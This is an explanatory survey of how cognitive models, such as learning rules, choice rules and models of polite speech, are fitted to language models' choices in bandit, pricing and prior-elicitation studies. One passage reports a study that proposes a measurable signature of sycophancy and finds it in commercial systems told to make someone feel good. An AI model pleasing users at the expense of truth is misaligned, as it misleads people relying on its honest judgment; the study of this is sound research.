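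## Fitting a small learning model to a system's choices

When a system makes a series of choices and sees the reward for each one, any choice may depend on all the outcomes before it. Comparing average choices across conditions wastes most of the data. A cognitive model can instead predict each choice from the choices and outcomes before it.

The usual task is a "bandit", named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The player repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards with unknown probabilities. A language model makes each choice in response to a prompt that lists the earlier choices and their results.

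### A learning rule and a choice rule

Most of these models combine two equations. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which dates from research on animal conditioning in 1972, updates the value V of the chosen option after a reward r:

V ← V + A(r − V).

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and the learning rate A, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it goes into the new value. The softmax rule turns the values into choice probabilities. With two options, X and Y,

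P(X) = exp(βV_X) / [exp(βV_X) + exp(βV_Y)].

The inverse temperature β sets how consistently the player picks the option with the higher value. At β = 0 the choice is random.

In an invented example, both values start at 0.5 and A is 0.2. One reward of 1 raises the chosen option's value to 0.6. The probability of choosing that option again is then 0.62 if β is 5 and 0.95 if β is 30.

Language models also have a sampling setting called temperature, which the experimenter controls. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so a high fitted β may partly reflect a low temperature.

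### From candidate models to a fitted one

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) work through the procedure on a 1,000-trial bandit task where one option pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. They begin with five candidate models.

| Candidate | How it chooses | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Biased guessing | Picks each option with a fixed probability | 1 |
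| Noisy win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats a rewarded choice and drops an unrewarded one, but sometimes guesses | 1 |
| Rescorla-Wagner with softmax | Favours the option with the higher learned value | 2 |
| Habit | Favours what it has chosen often of late, whatever that earned | 2 |
| Learned values plus habit | Adds the two influences together | 4 |

Before fitting, the investigator simulates each candidate model and looks for differences in simple statistics of the simulated choices. For example, win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice far more often after a reward than after none, while guessing and habit don't depend on the reward. If the candidates behave alike in simulation, the experiment needs a better design. In Wilson and Collins's experience, modelling rarely reveals much when simple statistics show no effect.

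The investigator next tests parameter recovery by simulating choices with known parameters, fitting the model to them and checking whether the estimates match the known values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the Rescorla-Wagner model. Recovery was fairly good overall, but estimates of β were best when its true value was between 1 and 10, and outside that range estimates of the learning rate were worse too. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports that in another small bandit task, only fairly low learning rates could be recovered.

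Recovery can also fail because two parameters have similar effects on choices. In the example above, A = 0.2 with β = 5 gives a 0.62 chance of repeating the rewarded choice, and so does A = 0.1 with β = 10. Only a longer history can distinguish these two settings. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, a study of people, found a correlation of −0.79 between the recovered parameters for value-guided and random exploration in a two-armed bandit. An apparent difference between two players on one such parameter may really be a difference on the other.

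Fitting means finding the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a system picks X and wins, picks X again and gets nothing, then picks Y. With starting values of 0.5 and A = 0.2, the model with β = 5 gives these three choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.52, which multiply to 0.16. With β = 30, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.95 and 0.65, which multiply to 0.31, so the higher β fits better. In practice, a program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities and searches for the parameters with the highest total. The search can stop at a local peak, so Wilson and Collins advise starting it from many different points. They also treat an estimate at the edge of its allowed range as a warning sign. According to *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), the available fitting methods are either very slow or hard to implement and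 debug.

A model with more parameters nearly always fits the same data better, so comparisons between candidates need a penalty. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × (log-likelihood),

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices, and lower is better. If a two-parameter model reaches a log-likelihood of −50 on 100 choices and a four-parameter model reaches −47 (invented figures), their scores are 109 and 112, and the simpler model wins. Another way is to score the candidates on held-out choices.

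The best-fitting model may still be a poor one, so the last step is to run it on the task by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option is rewarded 80% of the time for 50 trials and then stops being the better one. A model that repeats its previous choice with a fixed probability predicts people's next choices reasonably well, because people usually repeat their choices. But when it runs by itself, it can't adapt to the reversal because its choices don't depend on rewards.

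### Relative values and uneven learning

In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) applied this kind of analysis to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all long since superseded. They ran each model 30 times on each of five bandit tasks with each of two prompt styles, for a total of 1,200 runs.

In one task, the models learned about four pairs of slot machines with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. They always saw what both machines in a pair had paid. A final test then offered every possible pairing without feedback. A player who had learned the actual payouts would choose the $21 machine over the $18 one. But the $18 machine was the better of its pair and the $21 machine the worse, so a player who had learned only which machine usually won would wrongly choose the $18 machine, as people often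 do.

The language models did too, especially when the prompt explicitly compared the two payouts. Across tasks, these comparisons raised accuracy on the trained pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the final test from 77% to 73%.

To model this, Hayes and colleagues replaced the reward in the learning rule with a mixture,

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value scales a payout to between 0 and 1 using the range of all payouts seen so far, and the relative value does the same within the current pair. The eight candidate models came from three yes-or-no decisions: whether to include relative value, allow two learning rates, and allow a different β in the final test. Candidates with relative value won most often in four of the five tasks.

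The average ω was 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with explicit comparisons. If we take the average payouts and a range of $15 to $36, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and a relative value of 1, and the $21 machine has 0.29 and 0. Even an ω of 0.13 is enough to erase the $21 machine's advantage, since the mixture is then about 0.25 for both machines. With ω at 0.26, the $18 machine is ahead by 0.37 to 0.21.

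With the plain prompt, the learning rate averaged 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed a choice (the chosen machine did better than expected, or the other one worse) and 0.17 for outcomes that went against it. The models also favoured the machine listed first in the prompt. The fitted bias implies they would pick it about 76% of the time if both machines had equal values.

In simulations, a candidate model with two learning rates but no relative value reproduced only part of the preference for machines that had won in their pairs. It reproduced that part because a player who discounts bad news keeps repeating earlier choices. Relative value therefore seems to be needed, but some of what looks like relative value in the raw choices may be repetition.

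Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a base model, on the four-pair task and report a robust bias. Their figures support this only for the prompt with comparisons, where Gemma chose the relatively better machine 91% of the time, against 62.5% for an ideal player. With the plain prompt, it did so 61% of the time.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) instead tested 35 language models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, using ten behavioural measures from seven psychology experiments. One experiment, a set of four interleaved bandit tasks, yields a learning rate and an "optimism bias", the tendency to learn more from good surprises than bad ones. Among the seven best-known models, high learning rates were common and nearly all had a very strong optimism bias.

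The benchmark also showed that a model's score is a poor guide to its strategy. On a bandit task designed to measure exploration, nearly all of these seven models beat people while hardly exploring. On a task where players inflate a balloon that may burst, two versions of Llama 2 earned the same score, although one took extreme risks and the other took almost none.

### When choices hit the ceiling

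Two years later, Wang, Ward and Zhang found low learning rates in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026). They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between "Planet X" and "Planet Y" in runs of 100 trials. For each model at each of four sampling settings, they collected 200 runs with equal options (both gave a reward 25% of the time) and 200 with unequal ones (75% for X and 25% for Y).

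When the two planets were equally rewarding, a player had no reason to prefer either. The models nearly always began with planet X, and most runs then settled on one planet. At the strictest sampling setting, at least 90% of runs put 80 or more of their 100 choices on the same planet. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of unrewarded choices. When one planet was better, the same models chose it at least 95% of the time. The better planet was always X, so some of this success came from their habit of starting with X rather than from learning. Swapping the labels in half the runs would have shown how much the habit helped.

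Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model with softmax. The average learning rate was between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal options and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperature was about 4.99 in nearly every condition, just below the maximum of 5 that they had set.

They also calculated how reliably each parameter distinguished one run from another. The learning rate was very reliable, but the inverse temperature with equal options had a reliability close to zero because its estimate was nearly the same in every run.

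Raising the limit might not have produced a meaningful number. The next table shows the case of a player who chooses between two options whose values differ by 0.1 and picks the better one 100 times in a row.

| Inverse temperature | Chance of picking the better option | Exceptions expected in 100 choices | Log-likelihood of 100 choices without an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 38 | −47.4 |
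| 30 | 0.95 | 5 | −4.9 |
| 60 | 0.998 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 below zero |

The data rule out a β of 5 and make 30 unlikely, but they can't distinguish 60 from 100 or a million, so one can report only a lower bound. Offering options of nearly equal value would help, because a player with a β of 60 would then sometimes pick the worse one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, and they attribute the ceiling to real behaviour rather than the limit they set. At the end of the paper, however, they acknowledge that the learning model could be wrong. There are good reasons to think it is. Hayes and colleagues, whose values also ran from 0 to 1, set no such low limit and got an average β of about 20 during learning.

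A more serious problem is that the fitted model can't produce the behaviour it is meant to explain. Both values start at zero. If a run begins with three visits to X, and X is rewarded a quarter of the time, there is a 42% chance that none of the three is rewarded. Both values are then still zero, and the model gives Y a probability of one half, whatever its parameters. The real systems hardly ever switched. They probably had a tendency to repeat themselves that didn't depend on reward, like the habit model in Wilson and Collins's list. In a model without a habit term, a low learning rate can mimic this tendency, because it keeps a value from falling much after an unrewarded visit. The low learning rates may be partly due to the missing habit term.

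### Exploration in people and models

A player who always picks the option that looks best may never find a better one. Psychologists distinguish random exploration, which is noise in the choices, from directed exploration, which favours options the player knows little about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured both kinds in LLMs and people, using existing human data from the same tasks. In the simpler task, 45 people played 20 games of ten rounds with two options. In the harder one, 31 people chose among four options for 300 rounds while the average payouts drifted.

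Their choice rule gives each option a score of

β × (expected reward + φ × uncertainty + ρ if it was the last choice),

so φ measures directed exploration and ρ the tendency to repeat. The learning rule is Bayesian, and its learning rate falls as the player becomes more certain. For a player who knows how the two-option task generates its payouts, the rate for an option is 0.91 after the first reward from it, 0.48 after the second and 0.32 after the third.

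On the simple task, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed less directed exploration than people when they answered immediately. Asking them to think aloud first increased it, and DeepSeek-V3 then exceeded the human level. More thinking had a similar effect in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the drifting task, thinking also raised φ in most models, but φ stayed well below the human level. It remained negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which means they avoided the options they knew least about. People lost the least reward on this task. These models have since been replaced, and the result is not evidence of how their successors would perform.

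Zhang and colleagues checked that their procedure recovers known parameters, but they chose the known values to match people's, so the check is weak evidence about models whose estimates lie far outside the human range. In a second check, they fitted their equation to the choices of three standard bandit algorithms, none of which chooses in the way the equation describes. Several of the estimates made sense. For example, an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty got a large φ, and one that sometimes picks at random got a lower β as they increased the rate of random picks.

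Other estimates from the same check would mislead a reader who took the parameters' names literally. All three algorithms appeared to have a tendency to repeat their choices, although they have no such tendency built in and simply keep picking an option while it looks best. Increasing the uncertainty bonus lowered the estimated β, the parameter for random exploration, in an algorithm that doesn't choose at random. Zhang and colleagues describe the parameters as a projection of behaviour onto a human scale and don't claim that the models think as people do. This is the right way to read the parameters here and in the other studies in this section.

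*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. All five models did better than people, had higher learning rates and chose more consistently.

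This "learning rate" means nearly the opposite of the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Li and colleagues used a decay rule, in which A is the share of an old value that remains after each trial. A high A therefore means a long memory, as they interpret it, while in the Rescorla-Wagner rule it means the latest outcome quickly displaces earlier ones. Their result doesn't contradict the low rates that Wang and colleagues found, and averaging the two would be a mistake.

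In a betting task with stated odds, people and two language models differed in a way that can be seen without a fitted learning model. Players bet on whether a coin was under a red or a blue box, and the ratio of the colours ranged from 6:4 to 9:1. People bet more as the odds improved, while DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of the maximum at every ratio.

### Testing a theory of choice through its parameters

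A fitted parameter is more informative when a theory predicts how it should change. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, published in September 2026, tested such a prediction on 12 language models, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The theory, by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, concerns how people choose between, say, a plain jar of jam and a fancy one. The shopper values each jar at

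α_Q × quality − α_P × price.

The setting affects the weights. People attend more to quality in a farm shop, where they think of jam as a treat, and more to price in a convenience store, where they think of it as a staple.

Sun and colleagues wrote 140,000 problems about 100 products and put each in a context that suggested either pleasure or practicality. For instance, one context described the purchase as a small reward, and its counterpart described it as an ordinary purchase. Judged by choice rates alone, the models resemble people, because all 12 picked the expensive version more often in the pleasure contexts, on average more than twice as often.

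But a context could raise those rates without changing either weight, by making the expensive option more attractive regardless of its price or quality. To distinguish these possibilities, Sun and colleagues varied the price and quality of the expensive option in small steps and estimated how strongly each affected the choice. This required the models' answer probabilities, which limited the analysis to ten models and five kinds of context. A pleasure context made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the 50 combinations. If each sensitivity had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, about 25% would have fitted the theory.

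The models chose systematically. Doubling the expensive option's relative price made them choose it 15 percentage points less often, and doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often. The context also had the most effect on products that were neither clearly treats nor clearly necessities, as the theory predicts.

Sun and colleagues conclude that language models decide by different mechanisms from people. But they did not run the same problems on people, so the conclusion depends on the theory being right about human shoppers. Whether or not it is, the experiment shows that the theory describes only part of what these models do. It also shows that matching choice rates could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a shared mechanism.

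### Letting a small network find the rule

Each study so far could find only patterns that its authors had thought to write into an equation. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, replaced the equation with a very small recurrent neural network. Such a network carries some numbers from one trial to the next, as the Rescorla-Wagner model carries its values, but it learns from the data how to update them. Many of these networks had only one to four units, each carrying one number.

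The network receives the last choice, its result and the reward, and outputs a probability for each option. As in ordinary model fitting, training adjusts the network's weights to make one player's actual choices as probable as possible. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, while the usual cognitive models have 2 to 10 parameters, and Ji-An and colleagues consider the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) unsuitable for comparing them. Instead, they divided each player's trials into ten parts and used eight for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final score, then rotated the parts.

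The best tiny networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than over 30 established cognitive models, and networks with more units did no better. The tiny networks also predicted simulated choices as well as the learning rule that had produced them. However, they needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to overtake the cognitive models. In one task, training a large network on all subjects and then training a small network to imitate it for each subject reduced this to 350 trials. Predicting people's choices in more complex tasks required 5 to 20 units.

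In a network with one unit, the player's state is a single number, the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. The network can therefore be understood from a graph of how much that number changes after each kind of outcome. In a standard learning model, an unrewarded choice moves the player towards indifference, whereas a Bayesian player who knows that exactly one option is good at a time treats it as evidence for the other option. The network fitted to one monkey's choices moved towards indifference after unrewarded choices.

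The graphs also showed patterns that the older models left out. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a standard learning equation, the equation predicted choices nearly as well as the network did. Investigators can thus use a network to identify a term that may be missing, then test it in an equation people can read.

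They applied the same graphs to an artificial agent, a recurrent network trained to earn as much reward as possible in a two-stage task. The first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second stage, where the agent may receive a reward. Earlier researchers had concluded from how often such an agent repeats its choice after each kind of trial that it uses model-based reinforcement learning, which works out values from a learned map of the task. But the graph of the agent's log-odds differed from that of a model-based learner and closely resembled that of a Bayesian player, who infers which second stage is currently more likely to give a reward. The one small difference from the Bayesian player was that the same log-odds could change by slightly different amounts, depending on earlier trials.

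This is a good demonstration that simple choice statistics can support the wrong algorithm. It is limited to one small agent on one task, and Ji-An and colleagues didn't test a language model. The method should suit language models, though, because a researcher can collect thousands of trials from them at little cost and can read choice probabilities directly from some of them.

Language models can also write the candidate equations. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives one for a bandit task. It combines the Rescorla-Wagner and softmax rules with a third parameter that makes the values of unchosen options decay. An equation like this is easier to read than a network, but fitting it requires the same checks.

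### What a learning rate means when the weights are fixed

A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays a bandit, so a fitted learning rate doesn't measure how fast the network learns in the sense of training. Nor does anything oblige the model to keep a running value for each option, since the whole record is in its prompt. If one writes out the Rescorla-Wagner rule over many trials, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its past rewards (plus a remnant of the starting value), and the reward k outcomes before the latest has a weight of

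A × (1 − A)^k.

With a learning rate of A = 0.2, the latest reward has a weight of 0.20, the one before it 0.16, and the sixth most recent 0.07. For a language model, the learning rate describes how quickly an outcome loses influence as it moves further back in the prompt.

It may be wrong even as a description, because the model could weight its record in some other way. The add-one rule for counting successes, used earlier for urns and patients, is equivalent to a Rescorla-Wagner rule with a falling rate: one third for the first outcome, one quarter for the second and one thirteenth for the eleventh. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* reports a similar equivalence for its task, where a Rescorla-Wagner rule with an adaptive rate gives exactly the Bayesian player's expectations and choices. An investigator who fits a constant rate to such a player will tend to get a lower number from a long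 run than from a short one, although the player hasn't changed. This makes it risky to compare learning rates across studies with runs of different lengths.

Experimenters can check the description more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can edit the record of past outcomes. If an option paid out twice and then failed twice, a learning model with a starting value of 0.5 and a constant learning rate of 0.2 values it at 0.44. If the two failures came first, the value is 0.56. A player who only counts successes would treat the two records alike. Presenting both records to the same language model, with everything else unchanged, would show which account is closer to its behaviour. Changing one outcome at a time would show how much weight each outcome carries, without assuming the shape of the curve.

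If the curve fell off as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts, that would be good evidence about how the model uses its record in this task. It would not show that the network calculates a value or a prediction error, since other calculations can produce the same weights. Finding out whether it does requires searching its activations.

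## Inferring goals and prior assumptions from answers

The fitting procedure used for learning rates can also estimate what goals a system seems to have, or what it assumed before it saw any evidence. The investigator assumes that the answers come from a known kind of decision process, such as weighing several goals or applying Bayes' rule, and then finds the goal weights or prior assumptions that would make those answers likely. People make similar inferences informally. If someone calls a friend's cake "not terrible", most listeners infer that the cake was bad and that the speaker was trying to be nice.

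### A model of polite speech

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model of this situation. Ann has to tell Bob what she thought of his poem, which in her opinion deserves between 0 and 3 hearts. She can say that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing, which gives her eight possible remarks. If her true opinion is s, the probability that she makes remark u is

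P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U_total),

where

U_total = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pres × U_pres − cost.

This is the softmax rule again, with α in the role that β had for bandits. The three weights add up to 1.

- U_inf measures how informative the remark is. It is the logarithm of the probability that Bob, after hearing it, would give to Ann's true opinion.
- U_soc measures kindness. It is the number of hearts Bob would expect, on average, after hearing the remark.
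- U_pres measures appearances. Ann wants Bob to think that she has a certain mixture of motives, φ, where 1 means that she cares only about informing him and 0 that she cares only about his feelings. U_pres is the logarithm of the probability Bob would give to that mixture.
- The cost is higher for longer remarks, so "wasn't" costs more than "was".

Suppose the poem deserves 0 hearts and "it was terrible" leaves Bob 90% sure of 0 hearts and 10% sure of 1 heart. The remark then scores −0.11 on information and 0.1 on kindness. If "it wasn't terrible" leaves him with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for 0 to 3 hearts, it scores −1.61 on information and 1.3 on kindness. (These probabilities are invented.) To calculate U_pres, the model simulates Bob's reasoning about why Ann chose her words. "Amazing" could mean that the poem was amazing or that Ann was being nice, but "terrible" can hardly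 be an attempt at kindness.

Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people scenarios of this kind and told them that the speaker wanted to be informative, to be kind, or both, but never mentioned how the speaker wanted to appear. When the work was bad and the speaker had both goals, people tended to choose indirect remarks such as "it wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variance in the choices, but a model without the kindness term explained 96%, so the variance explained doesn't by itself show that all three terms are necessary. A Bayesian comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full model by at least 50,000 to 1.

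### Why one kind of choice is not enough

The simplest politeness models, as *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes them, have one weight on informing and give the rest to the listener's feelings. Even these are impossible to fit to a single kind of choice. In an invented example, a blunt remark about a bad cake scores 1 on information and 0 on kindness, and a kind remark scores 0 and 1. If w is the weight on information, the probability of the blunt remark is

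1 / (1 + exp(−α × (2w − 1))).

This is 77% for a speaker with w = 0.7 and α = 3, and also for one with w = 0.6 and α = 6. The second speaker cares less about information but follows their preferences more consistently. Repeating this choice any number of times would not distinguish the two speakers, but adding more remarks or situations would.

| Choice | w = 0.7, α = 3 | w = 0.6, α = 6 |
|---|---|---|
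| Bad cake: blunt or kind | 77%, 23% | 77%, 23% |
| Bad cake: blunt, kind or changing the subject (scores 0 and 0) | 70%, 21%, 9% | 75%, 23%, 2% |
| Good cake: praise (scores 1 and 1) or criticism (0 and 0) | 95%, 5% | 99.8%, 0.2% |

How often a speaker changes the subject reveals α, because doing so is neither informative nor kind. Answers about the good cake also reveal α, because praise is both informative and kind, so w does not affect the answer.

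However, extra data can't determine the units of kindness. If the investigator had scored each kind remark 2 for kindness instead of 1, w = 0.82 and α = 2.55 would fit the first speaker's choices in all three rows perfectly. A weight of 0.7 on information therefore means little without the investigator's scale for kindness.

### Fitting the model to language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted the three-goal model to commercial systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since replaced. Each company's systems answered with no reasoning, a low reasoning budget or a medium one. The scenarios matched those of the human study, except that ratings used 1 to 5 stars instead of hearts and there was no penalty for longer remarks. The systems chose from the eight remarks, which were listed in random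 order. In separate questions, they also judged which remarks were literally true of which ratings, because the three-goal model needs these meanings as an input.

When given no instruction about goals, systems that reasoned projected a more informative image than those that didn't. The mixture φ was 0.23 higher with low reasoning than with none, and 0.21 higher with medium reasoning. The actual weight on information was also higher with low reasoning for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not significantly so for Google. Murthy and colleagues attribute these differences to reasoning, but the systems that didn't reason were different models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash against 2.5, and ChatGPT-4o against o4-mini), so anything else that changed between the models could explain the differences. When only the reasoning budget changed, from low to medium, φ did not differ significantly.

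Instructions had larger effects. Telling a system to be informative raised φ and the weight on information. Telling it to make someone feel good lowered both and raised the weight on appearances. When told to do both, systems projected a more balanced mixture. In people, φ and the weight on information were also lower under the kind instruction than under the informative one, but the differences were much smaller (φ was 0.37 versus 0.49). Unlike the systems, people put the least weight on appearances under the kind instruction (0.44) and the most under the informative one (0.62). Exact comparisons with people are unsafe because the rating scales differed, and a kindness score over five stars has a wider range than one over four levels of hearts.

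Murthy and colleagues also proposed a high weight on appearing kind, with low weights on information and on kindness itself, as a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. All three companies' systems showed this signature when told to make someone feel good, most sharply when allowed a little reasoning. The low weight on kindness is odd, given that the instruction was to be kind. One possible reason is that being kind and appearing kind are hard to separate here. Yoon and colleagues point out that speakers who want to look kind and speakers who are kind both favour very positive remarks. A parameter recovery test, like those for learning models, would show how well the fit can separate the two. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from such a complex model may not be robust, and suggest testing the signature on models deliberately trained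 to be sycophantic.

The second part of the study tracked how the weights changed during training. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of two preference datasets with each of two standard algorithms, DPO and PPO. UltraFeedback is a synthetic dataset that rewards following instructions and telling the truth, while HH-RLHF contains human ratings and emphasizes harmlessness more. In all eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm, the weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, as the researchers had expected, and the choice of algorithm made little difference except to φ.

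The starting model mattered more than either. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, and neither collection made the two models converge. Murthy and colleagues suggest that pretraining data may be responsible. But both models had already been instruction-tuned, which could also have caused the difference, and two starting models are too few to tell which of their many differences matters.

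To check the fit, the researchers predicted held-out answers from the commercial systems. The mean squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for parameter values chosen at random. An error of 0.03 means the predicted probability of a remark was typically off by about 17 percentage points. Random values are also a weak baseline. A comparison with models that lack one of the goals, like the one Yoon and colleagues made for people, would better test whether all three are needed to explain the language models' answers.

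### When the speaker can say anything

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used the same scenarios twice, once with the eight remarks and once with free text. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.75, while the smallest models' answers hardly correlated with people's at all. The mean squared difference between GPT-4o and people was 0.026. Without any fitting, human answers predicted GPT-4o's about as well as the three-goal model predicted the systems in the other study, though the comparison is rough because the conditions differ. Language models also tended to pick the same remark nearly every time where people varied, which makes α hard to estimate for the same reason that β was hard to estimate in bandits.

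For the free-text version, Zhao and Hawkins collected 1,248 responses, half from people and half from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Only 527 rated the work with an adjective, as the eight remarks do, and only 35 of those used negation. The "wasn't terrible" strategy, the main behaviour the three-goal model explains, appeared in under 3% of responses. Language models often paired a compliment with a suggestion instead.

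A remark like "the icing was lovely, but it needed longer in the oven" can be both informative and kind. Suppose it scores 0.8 on both in the cake example. If the alternatives are the blunt remark and the kind one, and α = 3, a speaker with w = 0.7 would choose it 51% of the time, and so would a speaker with w = 0.3. Speakers with opposite priorities would therefore give the same answer most often. The eight fixed remarks make the weights easier to estimate by forcing a choice between being informative and being kind, which speakers can often avoid. They also make the formula usable, because turning utilities into probabilities requires a list of everything the speaker could have said. Murthy and colleagues tried to generate that list with language models, but the smaller models failed to produce remarks that covered the full range of opinions.

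People and language models differed most when the performance was good. In those cases, people used less of what linguists call negative politeness, such as hedging and indirect phrasing, while language models kept using it. Human judges still preferred the language models' responses to people's in 66% of comparisons, and the mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between preferred and rejected responses.

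### Recovering a prior from predictions

Working backwards to a prior needs a different kind of question. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict a total from the amount so far, such as a film's final earnings from its earnings to date. If one comes across something at a random moment, the elapsed time t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the total T, so its likelihood is 1/T. Film earnings follow a power law, in which the prior probability of T is proportional to T^(−g). Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to T^(−(g+1)) for totals of at least t, and the probability that the total exceeds some value x is then (t/x)^g. Setting this to one half gives the median prediction,

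x = 2^(1/g) × t.

Someone who always predicts double the amount so far has a prior with g = 1. Predicting four times the amount implies g = 0.5, and predicting 1.41 times implies g = 2.

This inference assumes that the person reports the median of the posterior and that the prior is a power law. If the person reports the mean instead, the prediction is g/(g − 1) times the amount so far, and doubling implies g = 2. A single answer can't show that the prior is a power law. Someone might predict that a man of 38 will live to 76, which is also a doubling, but wouldn't predict that a man of 76 will live to 152. The investigator has to ask about several elapsed times and check whether the ratio of predicted total to elapsed time stays constant.

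Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people's predictions were close to optimal given real-world statistics. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* objects that these predictions were averages over many people, and suggests that each person may have used simple heuristics. The same objection applies to pooled answers from a language model. Ku and colleagues report that *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Griffiths, Zhu, Grant and colleagues, 2024) used Griffiths and Tenenbaum's approach to recover GPT-4's priors about how long or how large things are.

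### Chains of answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method from psychology that estimates a prior without assuming its shape. To find GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put that age in the next prompt, and repeated this 12 times. They ran 100 chains and took the distribution of the final answers as the prior.

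For a Bayesian learner, this works because each round leaves the prior unchanged. If hypotheses come from the prior P(h) and data come from P(d | h), the pairs follow the learner's joint distribution. Replacing each hypothesis with a fresh draw from the posterior P(h | d) keeps the pairs in that distribution, so the new hypotheses also follow the prior. If a chain starts from a different distribution, the influence of its starting point gradually fades. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

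Suppose a learner believes that 80% of urns contain mostly red balls (70% red) and 20% contain mostly blue ones (30% red). In each round, the experimenter draws one ball from an urn of the kind the learner last named. The learner then names a kind again, choosing each with its posterior probability given that ball. If the learner starts with "mostly blue", the chance that it names "mostly red" is 0.71 after one round, 0.79 after two and 0.80 after three, which matches its prior.

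Zhu and Griffiths first tested GPT-4 on topics for which psychologists had already measured human priors. The modes of GPT-4's distributions matched people's for all six everyday quantities, including cake baking times and the length of poems. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4 was more realistic. For coins, both GPT-4's answers and people's drifted towards the extremes, as if most coins always landed heads or always landed tails. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons visually because the human data were available only as charts.

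They also applied the method to events that GPT-4 tends to avoid predicting when asked directly. Each prompt gave a year for an earlier stage, such as human-level AI, and asked for the year of the later one. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. The method recovers a prior only if the experimenter generates data in the way the learner assumes. Picking a random age between 1 and the man's lifespan is a reasonable match for meeting a stranger. For the AI question, the procedure requires GPT-4 to treat human-level AI as equally likely to arrive in any year between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI, and there is much less reason to think it does.

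### What the chain measures if the system is not Bayesian

Zhu and Griffiths say their key assumption is that the model answers by sampling from a posterior. If it doesn't, the estimated prior can be wrong. In the urn example, the posterior for "mostly red" is 0.90 after a red ball and 0.63 after a blue one. A learner with the same beliefs who always gave the more probable answer would therefore say "mostly red" every time, and the chain would give an estimated prior of 100% instead of 80%.

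Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, used the same reasoning to question the coin result. In that task, the model is shown the outcome of 10 flips and predicts the number of heads in 100. Suppose it copies the proportion, predicting 30 heads after 3 out of 10. The experimenter then simulates 10 flips of a coin with a 30% chance of heads and shows the model the result. The number of heads varies from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays because the copied proportion makes every later flip land the same way. The final answers therefore cluster at the two extremes even though the model has no prior assumptions about coins.

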